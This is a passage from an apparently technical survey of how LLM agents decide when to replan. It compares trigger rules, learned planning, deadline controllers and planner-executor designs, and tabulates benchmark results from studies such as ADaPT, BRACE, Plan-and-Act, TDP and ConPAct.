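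When an error appears later than the mistake that caused it, the message can also suggest the wrong cause. If the agent mistakes a film for Instagram, it may see no error until the last call, when SelectBetween finds no "employees" attribute. A planner given only this message would probably try "employee_counts", when it should search for Instagram again. The harness can reduce this risk by including the earlier results in the replanning prompt, but the model still has to find the mistake in them.

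Error triggers also sometimes make an agent replan unnecessarily. If a server times out once, the same call may work a second later, in which case a new plan wastes tokens. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes 300 cases that test recovery from tool failures, 1,109 that require a complete plan, and 900 that require the next actions in a partly finished task.

#### Splitting a step when the agent fails at it

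An agent can catch more failures if the model judges whether a step has worked. In *ADaPT*, a ReAct-style agent called the *executor* first tries the whole task. It writes "task completed" if it thinks it has succeeded and "task failed" if it can't go on, and it has a limit on its steps. If it fails, a planner splits the task into smaller ones, typically three to five. The executor then tries each of these, and the planner splits any that fail, down to a maximum depth.

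The planner joins the smaller tasks with AND if all of them have to succeed, or with OR if one is enough. If the agent can't find a mug, for example, the planner might write "find a mug on the countertop OR find a mug in the cabinet". The agent looks in the cabinet only if the countertop has no mug.

*ADaPT* (Findings of NAACL 2024) used GPT-3.5 for its main tests, so its results are dated. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. TextCraft is a text game in which the agent makes Minecraft items and must sometimes make the ingredients first.

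| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Fixed plan, then an executor for each step | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| ReAct, best of several attempts | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

ADaPT's lead over plain ReAct can't come only from its extra attempts, since ReAct still did far worse when it was run repeatedly. Unlike Reflexion, ADaPT reworks only the part that failed.

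Repeated ReAct scored lower than a single attempt in two of the environments, even though it was supposed to keep the best result for each task. The most likely reason is chance variation between runs, which must amount to a few points, but ADaPT's margins are larger than that.

The weak point is the executor's judgement of whether it has succeeded. If it writes "task completed" after buying the wrong shirt, the system won't call the planner. In the reported tests, these judgements closely matched the real outcomes, but a text game's output shows clearly whether the agent is holding a mug. A research agent gets no such confirmation that it has found the right fact.

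### Reacting to surprises

A plan can also become wrong before any action fails. In the cooking games Overcooked and Burrito, two players share a kitchen. If one player switches from chopping vegetables to washing dishes while the other is on the way to the sink, both end up washing dishes, and the game reports no error.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent that replans when its partner does something unexpected. A language model chooses the agent's next job, and a simpler program carries out the moves. Another program estimates the partner's job from its moves using Bayes' rule:

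new belief in a job ∝ old belief × probability of the partner's recent moves if it were doing that job

The agent replans if its partner's recent moves are very unlikely for the job the agent thought the partner was doing. Suppose the agent believes the partner is chopping, and a chopping player has a 10% chance of making each move towards the sink. Three such moves in a row have a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001, which could be low enough to trigger a new plan.

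The agent checks for surprise before it updates its belief, because its updated belief might already be that the partner is washing dishes, and the moves would no longer look strange. To avoid reacting to noise, it also requires that its earlier estimate was confident and stable, and that it has not replanned very recently.

Goel and colleagues compared this trigger with three general rules: replan every ten steps, replan when the partner finishes a job or picks up a relevant item, and replan when a separate language model recommends it. All four versions had the same information about the partner. The table gives the average reward for two kitchen layouts and three groups of partners, with the number of replans per game in brackets.

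| Kitchen and partners' preferred jobs | Surprise | Every 10 steps | Finished job or item | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43.0) | 1,510 (169.0) | 1,480 (119.0) |
| Open, chopping and cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) | 304 (50.4) | 403 (34.0) |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51.0) | 1,370 (115.0) | 1,400 (98.0) |
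| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (66.9) | 629 (107.1) | 721 (97.1) |
| Ring, chopping and cooking | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76.3) | 202 (87.5) | 201 (110.6) |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (52.8) | 455 (110.9) | 558 (103.3) |

The surprise trigger replanned least often in every row. In the first row, it replanned 2.0 times per game, while the others replanned 43 to 169 times for about the same reward. Rewards in that row had a standard deviation of 410 over 20 games, so the differences of up to 53 points could easily be due to chance.

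The surprise trigger didn't always earn the most. In the open kitchen with partners who preferred chopping and cooking, planning every ten steps earned 178 points more, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. In a third kitchen, where the players depend closely on each other, no version earned more than 19 points. Counting that kitchen, the surprise trigger had the highest reward in three of nine settings. It greatly reduces the computation used for replanning but doesn't reliably increase reward.

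Developers who use a second model to decide whether to replan may find that their agent replans very often. In most settings, the judge triggered a new plan about 100 times per game, and each check requires another model call.

In another test, Goel and colleagues compared a version of the agent that received its estimate of the partner's job only as text in the planner's prompt with one that used the estimate only to trigger replanning. In the first setting in the table, the reward rose from 1,080 to 1,190 with the text alone, to 1,405 with the trigger alone, and to 1,533 with both. The pattern held in most settings. This fits the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, in which agents often carried on despite contradictory evidence in their input, whereas a trigger forces the model to choose again when the evidence arrives.

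#### Watching for stalled progress

A robot can make the simpler prediction that its current step will move steadily towards completion. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this prediction to reduce how often a large model has to monitor a robot. In this system, a large model that reads images and text writes the plan, and smaller models turn commands such as "grasp the pot" into movements.

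The smaller model also outputs its progress through the current step as a number from 0 to 1. In training, the target rises evenly from 0 on the first frame of a step to 1 on the last. During a task, ordinary code monitors the number and starts the next step when it passes a threshold, such as 0.90. If the number stops rising, as it does after a missed grasp, the code calls the large model for a new plan.

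The alternative was to have the large model check the robot every five steps. The table gives the average number of calls to the large model per task on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The counts exclude the initial planning call.

| Movement model | Check every 5 steps | Replan on stalled progress | Tasks with a replan | Success after a replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 109.5 | 1.988 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
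| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.2 | 0.304 | 12.2% | 34.4% |
| π0.5 | 57.2 | 0.228 | 11.4% | 61.4% |

OpenVLA, the weakest of the three, needed a new plan most often. When it had trouble, it needed about five plans on average and still failed more than half the time.

Replanning raised overall success only slightly. After Lei and colleagues retrained the movement models to follow single commands, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94.8% of tasks without the planner and 95.6% with it, while π0.5 completed 96.0% without it and 97.2% with it. The trigger's main benefit is that the planner can stay idle most of the time.

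The progress number is also only an estimate based on how long a step normally takes. In one simulated run, some steps ended before the robot had achieved their goals. The planner detected the mismatch, rewrote the rest of the plan and had the robot repeat the failed pick-and-place. A rule that counted every finished step as a success would have missed this failure, just as replanning only after an error misses a search that returns the wrong page.

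### Training the model to decide

Instead of writing a rule, a developer can let the model choose when to plan. But when Paglieri and colleagues tried this with prompting alone, telling models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either at every step or never.

They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. First, the model imitated 1,024 Crafter games played by Llama 3.3 70B, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. From these it learned to write a plan before some actions but not others. They then trained it on the game with reinforcement learning. They trained a second version the same way, but with no plans in its examples. The table gives the reward.

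| Training | Never plans | Plans when it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without examples to imitate, the model did worse when it planned, and it wrote about 10,800 tokens per game. After both imitation and reinforcement learning, the planning model scored 0.387 and wrote about 1,700 tokens per game. Most of its advantage over the non-planning version was present after imitation, when it led by 0.057. Reinforcement learning widened the lead to 0.089.

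The trained model slightly outscored the untrained 70B model that planned every four steps (0.387 against 0.379) and generated 85% fewer tokens. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that learned planning can be more effective than a larger model. But only the small model had been trained on the game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

None of the four versions trained with reinforcement learning plans at a fixed interval either. The results therefore show that a model trained with plans beats one trained without them, but not that it chooses better times to plan than a fixed schedule would.

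Paglieri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge those moments separately. After both stages, the model completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as a new threat. After imitation alone, the shares were 16% and 35%. The other 39% of the final model's plans were in neither group, so its timing was still poor.

In early experiments, some agents stopped planning altogether when researchers penalized them for planning too often. When the researchers later applied a small penalty for each token in a plan, the agents wrote fewer and shorter plans and earned nearly the same reward. The agents may have learned to apply the strategy when choosing actions, without writing it out first. If so, writing plans helps most while a model is still learning.

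Written plans also let a person guide the agent. The trained agent never collected diamonds, Crafter's final goal, on its own, but it did so after about 20 attempts when a person supplied the plans.

### Replanning against a deadline

When an agent acts in real time, even a well-timed plan can arrive too late. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, built a controller called BRACE that sets limits on both the timing and the cost of replanning. It accepts any of the usual triggers, such as a timer, repeated failures or a risk of collision. It then allows a new plan only if

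trigger present, and steps since last planning call ≥ δ, and steps since last plan change ≥ ω

The first limit, δ, is a *cooldown* that prevents several planning calls in quick succession. The second, ω, is a *commit window* that gives each new plan time to work. Repeated failures can override both. BRACE sets a deadline and a maximum number of input tokens for each call that goes ahead. A second component removes less important text from the history to stay within that maximum.

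In a simulation of eight agents at a road intersection, the agents succeeded in every run with or without BRACE. But BRACE reduced the share of planning calls that missed their 2.5-second deadline from 100% to 4.7%, and cut the average input from 2,934 tokens to 1,114. In a simulated navigation task, it reduced missed deadlines from 85.5% to 4.7%, again with no change in success. A benchmark that reported only success would not have shown the missed deadlines in either task.

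Much of this improvement came from shorter prompts, and little came from better timing. On the navigation task, shortening the prompt without the rest of BRACE also reduced missed deadlines to single digits, and keeping only the most recent 20 tokens eliminated them. In another set of navigation runs, agents succeeded 53.3% of the time whether they replanned about 4.5 times per run or never, so replanning did not improve their success rate.

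Replanning mattered more on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues tested agents on a more difficult version of a robot task in which the agents pass a shoe. BRACE succeeded in 80% of runs, while an agent without a plan, one with a fixed plan and one that replanned without limits failed every time. The unlimited agent's failure is puzzling because it met its deadline in over 70% of its calls. The comparison also doesn't show which part of BRACE made the difference.

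They also tested a real robot arm on two tasks. The table gives the success rate, with replans per run in brackets.

| Task | One plan | Replanning without limits | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up fruit | 8% (0) | 24% (3.4) | 40% (1.9) |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0% (0) | 12% (3.8) | 32% (2.2) |

Here BRACE did better while replanning less often. Replanning was still slow. On the fruit task, 5% of BRACE's planning calls took more than 22.8 seconds.

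### Repairing, replacing or abandoning a plan

A trigger shows only that something may be wrong. The agent can then repair the damaged part, write a new plan or give up and ask a person. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a mathematical model of this choice. Let d be the share of the remaining plan that the damage affects. The values of the three options are

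- repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σD_R
- new plan: V − c_P − σD_P
- abandon: W

V is the value of finishing the task with the best plan now available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that plan. The costs of repairing and replanning are c_R and c_P. D_R and D_P are the numbers of actions changed by repairing and replanning, and σ is the cost of each change to people or other agents who rely on the old plan. W is the value of the best alternative to finishing the task, such as handing the task to a person.

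Repair becomes less worthwhile as the damage spreads, while the value of a new plan stays the same. If a new plan is worth more than giving up, the agent should repair when d is below some threshold and replan when it is above. The threshold rises with σ, and if σ is high enough, repair is always better than a new plan. For example, a traveller whose colleagues have arranged meetings around an itinerary would rather change one flight than get a slightly better trip with every date moved.

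How far damage spreads depends on the dependency graph. If one randomly chosen action fails in a plan of n actions, the average number the agent has to check is

1 + R/n

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other steps. The Google and Instagram plan has four actions and four such pairs, so an average failure affects two actions. A chain of four dependent calls has six pairs, and an average failure affects 2.5. The gap grows with length. A chain of 20 calls averages 10.5, while 20 independent calls average 1. Plans with more parallel steps are therefore easier to repair, besides being faster to run.

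Tewari also concludes that if planning used no resources, the only reason to keep an old plan would be that others depend on it. This conclusion relies on the basic model's assumption that a new plan is the best available. The Crafter results contradict that assumption for the language models that Paglieri and colleagues tested, since a lone agent played worse when it replanned often, even before counting the tokens used for planning.

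Tewari's numerical checks test the mathematics, not how real agents behave. But the model fits a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents that Tewari cites, in which full replanning, partial repair and small edits each worked best in some conditions. Replanning changed six to nine parts of the itinerary, while repair changed one or two.

### From games and robots to tool calls

Most of this evidence comes from games and robots, and the specific replanning intervals are the part that carries over least well to tool-using agents. A Crafter step is one small move that the agent can usually correct on the next turn, while a single tool call can return a long document or send a payment, so the Crafter results don't imply that a research agent should plan every four calls. The harm from constant replanning may shrink as models improve, because in Paglieri and colleagues' framework replanning causes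 less instability as plans get better.

Surprise triggers need a prediction to compare with the result. A program can predict a cook's next move or a robot's progress because the possibilities are few, but it can't predict the text of a web page. A planner could still state what it expects from each call, such as "#E2 should be a company", and code or a small model could check the result. That check would catch the film called Instagram because it isn't a company, but it wouldn't catch the wrong company. None of these studies tests such a check on search engines or databases.

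Deadlines of a few seconds matter little to an agent that writes a report overnight. The growing history that caused BRACE's missed deadlines is also a problem for tool-using agents. But removing text from the middle of that history disrupts prompt caching, so the shorter prompt could cost more than the longer one it replaced.

Cooldowns and limits on repeated plans require no prediction and could work in almost any harness. But a cooldown can delay the response to a real problem, so an agent that can send emails or move money would need an exception that lets it replan before those actions.

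Aghzal and colleagues tested web agents, whose work is closer to everyday tool use. A trigger much like ADaPT's prompted the agents to replan, and after one round of replanning they completed a larger share of their subgoals.

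## Designs that plan at one level and adapt at another

Many developers combine upfront and interleaved planning by using each at a different level of the task. A *planner* divides the task into subgoals, such as "find the library" and "get walking directions". An *executor* then works on each subgoal in an interleaved loop, choosing one click or tool call at a time. A subgoal leaves out the details most likely to be wrong, such as where a button is, so it can remain usable when something unexpected would make a planned list of clicks fail. ADaPT and the web agents that Aghzal and colleagues tested both work roughly this way.

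### One task through a planner and an executor

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows part of a run on the online map OpenStreetMap. The user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at CMU, a university in Pittsburgh. The planner reads the question and the site's opening page, then writes seven steps: search for libraries at CMU, pick one, open the directions form, enter the museum, enter the library, select walking, and read the time.

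In Plan-and-Act, the executor receives the plan and the current page and returns one action, in this case a map search for "Library at CMU". The new page shows "No results found". The executor doesn't have to detect the failure, because the planner runs again after every action. The planner receives the new page along with the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan that begins with a search for libraries near CMU.

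The new plan fixes the search but changes the task. The user asked for a walking time and specified a library at CMU, but the plan now allows any nearby library and ends by reporting which one is closest. An executor could follow every step correctly and still answer the wrong question.

The plan also serves as the agent's memory. If the user wants to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the first plan can only include a step to identify that person. Once the page shows the name, the planner writes it into the next plan. The executor deletes old page text, so a fact the planner doesn't copy into the plan may be lost.

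### Fixed plans and updated plans

Erdogan and colleagues tested the design on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites including a shop, a forum and a map. Llama 3.3 70B played both roles. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6 | 43.6 |
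| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |

The first row is the single interleaved agent, which works in the style of ReAct and uses the same model. An untrained planner made the trained executor much worse, probably because its plans didn't fit the websites. A trained planner with a fixed plan beat the single agent by 11 tasks, and updating the plan added another 17.

The executor read every page even when the plan was fixed, so the last gain must come from changing the subgoals. Fixed plans worked well for jobs such as sorting a table or posting a comment. They failed when a step required the executor to "analyze" results the planner had never seen.

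Training accounts for some of these gains. GPT-4o wrote about 15,000 extra example plans for the planner, and the updating planner also learned from examples of revised plans. The single agent had no equivalent examples, although nearly doubling its training data had helped it complete only one more task. WebRL, a single agent based on Llama 3.1 70B and trained with reinforcement learning, scored 49.1%, which is better than the system with a fixed plan but eight tasks behind the one with an updated plan.

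In the Crafter experiments, by contrast, an untrained Llama 3.3 70B did worse when it planned at every step than when it planned every four steps. Erdogan and colleagues didn't test any interval between never replanning and always replanning. They acknowledge that replanning after every action is inefficient and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

### Limiting a new plan to one subtask

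A new plan for the whole task can disturb parts that were working, as the library example shows. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, try to prevent this with Task-Decoupled Planning, or TDP. It needs no training and gives a model three roles:

1. A supervisor draws a dependency graph of subtasks.
2. For each subtask that is ready to start, a planner writes a short plan.
3. An executor carries out the plan one action at a time.

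The planner and executor receive only the description of their subtask, the results it depends on, and what has happened within it so far. After every action, the supervisor marks the subtask as completed, failed or unfinished. If the observations conflict with the plan, the planner rewrites only that subtask's plan. The supervisor can revise the rest of the graph once the current batch of subtasks ends.

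In one example, a traveller from Colorado Springs wants to visit two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. The first subtask chooses the cities, and two more then search for flights and hotels. The flight subtask finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so its planner considers other transport while the hotel subtask continues unchanged.

This works if the problem is confined to one subtask. But a more expensive journey home leaves less money for hotels, and the hotel planner has no access to that price. If there is no way home from Peoria at all, the agent has to choose another city and has wasted its hotel search. The supervisor could correct either problem, but only after both searches have ended.

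Li, Xu and colleagues compared TDP with ReAct and an untrained version of Plan-and-Act. ScienceWorld is a text game about simple science experiments. For TravelPlanner, the table gives the share of the user's requirements, such as the budget, that the agent met.

| Test | Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, % correct | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72 | 57 | 73 |
| HotpotQA, % correct | GPT-4o | 73 | 48 | 69 |
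| ScienceWorld, reward | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| ScienceWorld, reward | GPT-4o | 50.6 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| TravelPlanner, % of requirements met | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |
| TravelPlanner, % of requirements met | GPT-4o | 15.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

TDP clearly beats the untrained Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA, but it scores about the same as ReAct on both HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, where each score is based on 100 tasks. Its best result against ReAct is on TravelPlanner with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only one of its 120 plans satisfied every constraint. With GPT-4o, none did.

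The paper's headline reduction of up to 82% is in output tokens on HotpotQA, compared with Plan-and-Act. The token comparison leaves out ReAct and doesn't count input tokens, which could be considerable because the supervisor reads the latest result after every action.

### Where a larger model helps most

In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a larger model helps most as the planner, the actor, or the memory manager, which retrieves records of earlier successes. They first compared their three-role system with a single ReAct-style agent on four live websites, with a limit of 15 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

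| Model | Single agent | Planner and actor | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

Splitting the work raised the weakest model's score by 28 points but the strongest model's by fewer than 5. If that pattern continues, newer models may benefit very little. The split system also makes three model calls per step when it uses memory, while the single agent makes one. Wu and colleagues argue that the gains are too large to come from extra computation, but they don't report results for a single agent that makes the same number of calls.

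They then enlarged one role at a time and fitted the line

success rate = α log(model size) + β

The slope α was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave 15.6, slightly less than enlarging the planner alone, so these estimates are rough. Still, a small memory manager seems to be good enough.

On the MATH problems described earlier, a larger executor helped more than a larger planner. The two results are compatible because the two systems divide the work differently. Wu and colleagues' planner rewrites its plan at every step and gives the next step to the actor, which then has to find the right button or field. On MATH, the planner listed the subproblems once and the executor had to solve them. The larger model seems to help most in whichever role involves the harder decisions.

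Wu and colleagues trained only the planner with reinforcement learning, and they trained a single agent on the same data. Across nine groups of web tasks, the split system scored 35.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 26.1% for the single agent. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores were 35.8% and 30.3%. Some of the split system's lead may come from its memory, which the single agent lacked. With Qwen3-VL-8B, training the planner raised the split system's score by only 0.6 points.

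#### Counting the extra calls

Suppose a task takes 12 actions in four subtasks and nothing goes wrong. The number of model calls depends on how often the other roles run.

| Design | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Single interleaved agent | 12 |
| Planner that writes subgoals once, with an executor | 13 |
| Plan-and-Act | 24 |
| TDP | 30 to 33 |
| Planner, actor and memory manager | 36 |

A split system can make up for the extra calls by taking fewer steps. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wu and colleagues' trained system took an average of 173 seconds per task across the four websites, compared with 168 for the untrained single agent. On the course website Coursera, tasks took 154 seconds, compared with the single agent's 134. They report a speedup there, but they mistakenly quote the single agent's time for Amazon.

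### When the planner and actor disagree about the facts

Two model calls can read the same screen differently. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The actor misread a box's position as one column too far to the right, so it pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle impossible to solve.

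To measure such disagreements, the researchers had both roles fill in the same short form about the situation and compared the answers with ordinary code. They used Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent follows instructions. When Claude Opus 5 played both roles, its answers differed between them at 26.5% of handoffs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 41.6%. When text replaced the screenshots, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%. Misread images therefore explain most, but not all, of the disagreement for these two models.

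At least one disagreement occurred in 85.0% of the failed runs, but this figure alone is weak evidence about what caused the failures. If the roles disagree at 26.5% of handoffs, a run with six independent handoffs has an 84% chance of at least one disagreement, even if disagreements do no harm.

The researchers also found that the actor departed from its subgoal in 31.1% of failed runs and that a lack of ability played a part in 8.4%. The reported shares add up to more than 100%, so some runs had more than one fault. To fix such a run, a developer has to work out whether to change the planner, the actor or the message between them.

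A controlled test gives stronger evidence that misreadings do harm. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the actor, returned control to the planner in its first response only 0.4% of the time. When it also received the relevant facts from Opus 5, it did so 94.5% of the time. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. A planner that relies on the actor to report problems could therefore wait a long time before learning of one.

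Li, Zhang and colleagues propose ConPAct, which pauses action when the two forms conflict. It shows the planner and actor the disputed facts and lets them discuss and revise their answers. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, this raised success on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%. But the two roles can still agree on a wrong answer. On OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop tasks, ConPAct beat the better of ReAct and the ordinary planner-actor split by only 0.8 to 1.0 points, or about three or four tasks.

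#### The same model with and without a split

The paper also has one of the better tests of whether splitting the work helps. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models both as single agents and as a separate planner and actor, with the same budget of training tokens. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| System | Sokoban | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Single 8B agent | 44.4 | 8.8 |
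| 8B planner, 8B actor | 35.6 | 7.8 |
| 32B planner, 8B actor | 45.4 | 11.9 |
| Single 32B agent | 60.1 | 18.5 |
| 32B planner, 32B actor | 50.7 | 15.8 |
| 32B planner, 32B actor, trained on consistent exchanges | 68.4 | 39.7 |

With ordinary training, splitting the planner from the actor lowered the score at both model sizes. The same happened in the two other games tested. On Sokoban, an 8B actor with a 32B planner scored only one point higher than a single 8B agent and far lower than a single 32B agent. The larger planner probably helped so little because one bad push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable.

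Training on examples in which the planner and actor agreed, or resolved a disagreement, made the split design perform better than a single agent. Without training to handle the disagreements that the split creates, the design performed worse.

### Short programs inside an interleaved loop

An agent can also adapt at the higher level and plan at the lower one. It chooses each step from the latest result, but a step can be a short program that makes many tool calls. In the earlier notation, aₜ is a whole program and oₜ is only what the program prints.

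Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a design in which Claude writes Python code that calls tools as functions. The code runs in an isolated container. It pauses at each tool call until the developer's application returns the result, then continues without another model call. Claude reads the final output and chooses its next step.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which members of a team exceeded their travel budget. If the model calls the tools directly, more than 2,000 expense items for 20 people enter its context. If a program makes the calls instead, it fetches all the records in parallel, adds up each person's expenses, compares the totals with the limits and prints the names of the two or three people who went over. This reduces the text that reaches the model from 200 KB to about 1 KB.

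Anthropic has published the following results from its own tests, so they aren't independent. They compare Claude with and without the feature, which shows what the programs add to an interleaved agent.

| Work | Tokens or cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens (43,588 to 27,297) | Not given for these tasks |
| Web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
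| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | No change |
| τ²-bench, customer service | About 8% higher cost | No change |

The saving disappears on τ²-bench because each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, so a program has nothing to combine. Anthropic also warns against using programs when the model has to think about each result before the next call. Claude can't use its browser and desktop tools from these programs, so a web agent still needs a model call between clicks.

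*Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai on the network company Cloudflare's blog, describes the same idea in the programming language TypeScript. They report that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way. They suggest that models have seen far more real TypeScript in training than examples of tool calls. Cloudflare reported in a later post that it had applied Code Mode to its entire service through two tools, one to search for operations and one to run code.

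By Cloudflare's own figures, reported by InfoQ (2026), this reduced the tokens needed to give an agent access to over 2,500 operations from more than 1.17 million to about 1,000. These figures cover the descriptions of the operations, not the tokens used to complete a task. Much of this reduction doesn't require programs. In an example from Anthropic, letting the model search for tools as needed cut the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, with no change in how the model called them.

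Keeping intermediate results away from the model can also hide mistakes. Anthropic's budget program adds up everything a person claimed in the quarter and compares the total with the travel limit. If someone had also claimed for a laptop, the program would count it as travel. The model might notice this if it read the items, but it can't when it sees only a name and a total. The program could reduce this risk by printing the items behind each name on the final list, since those items would still be a small fraction of the 2,000.
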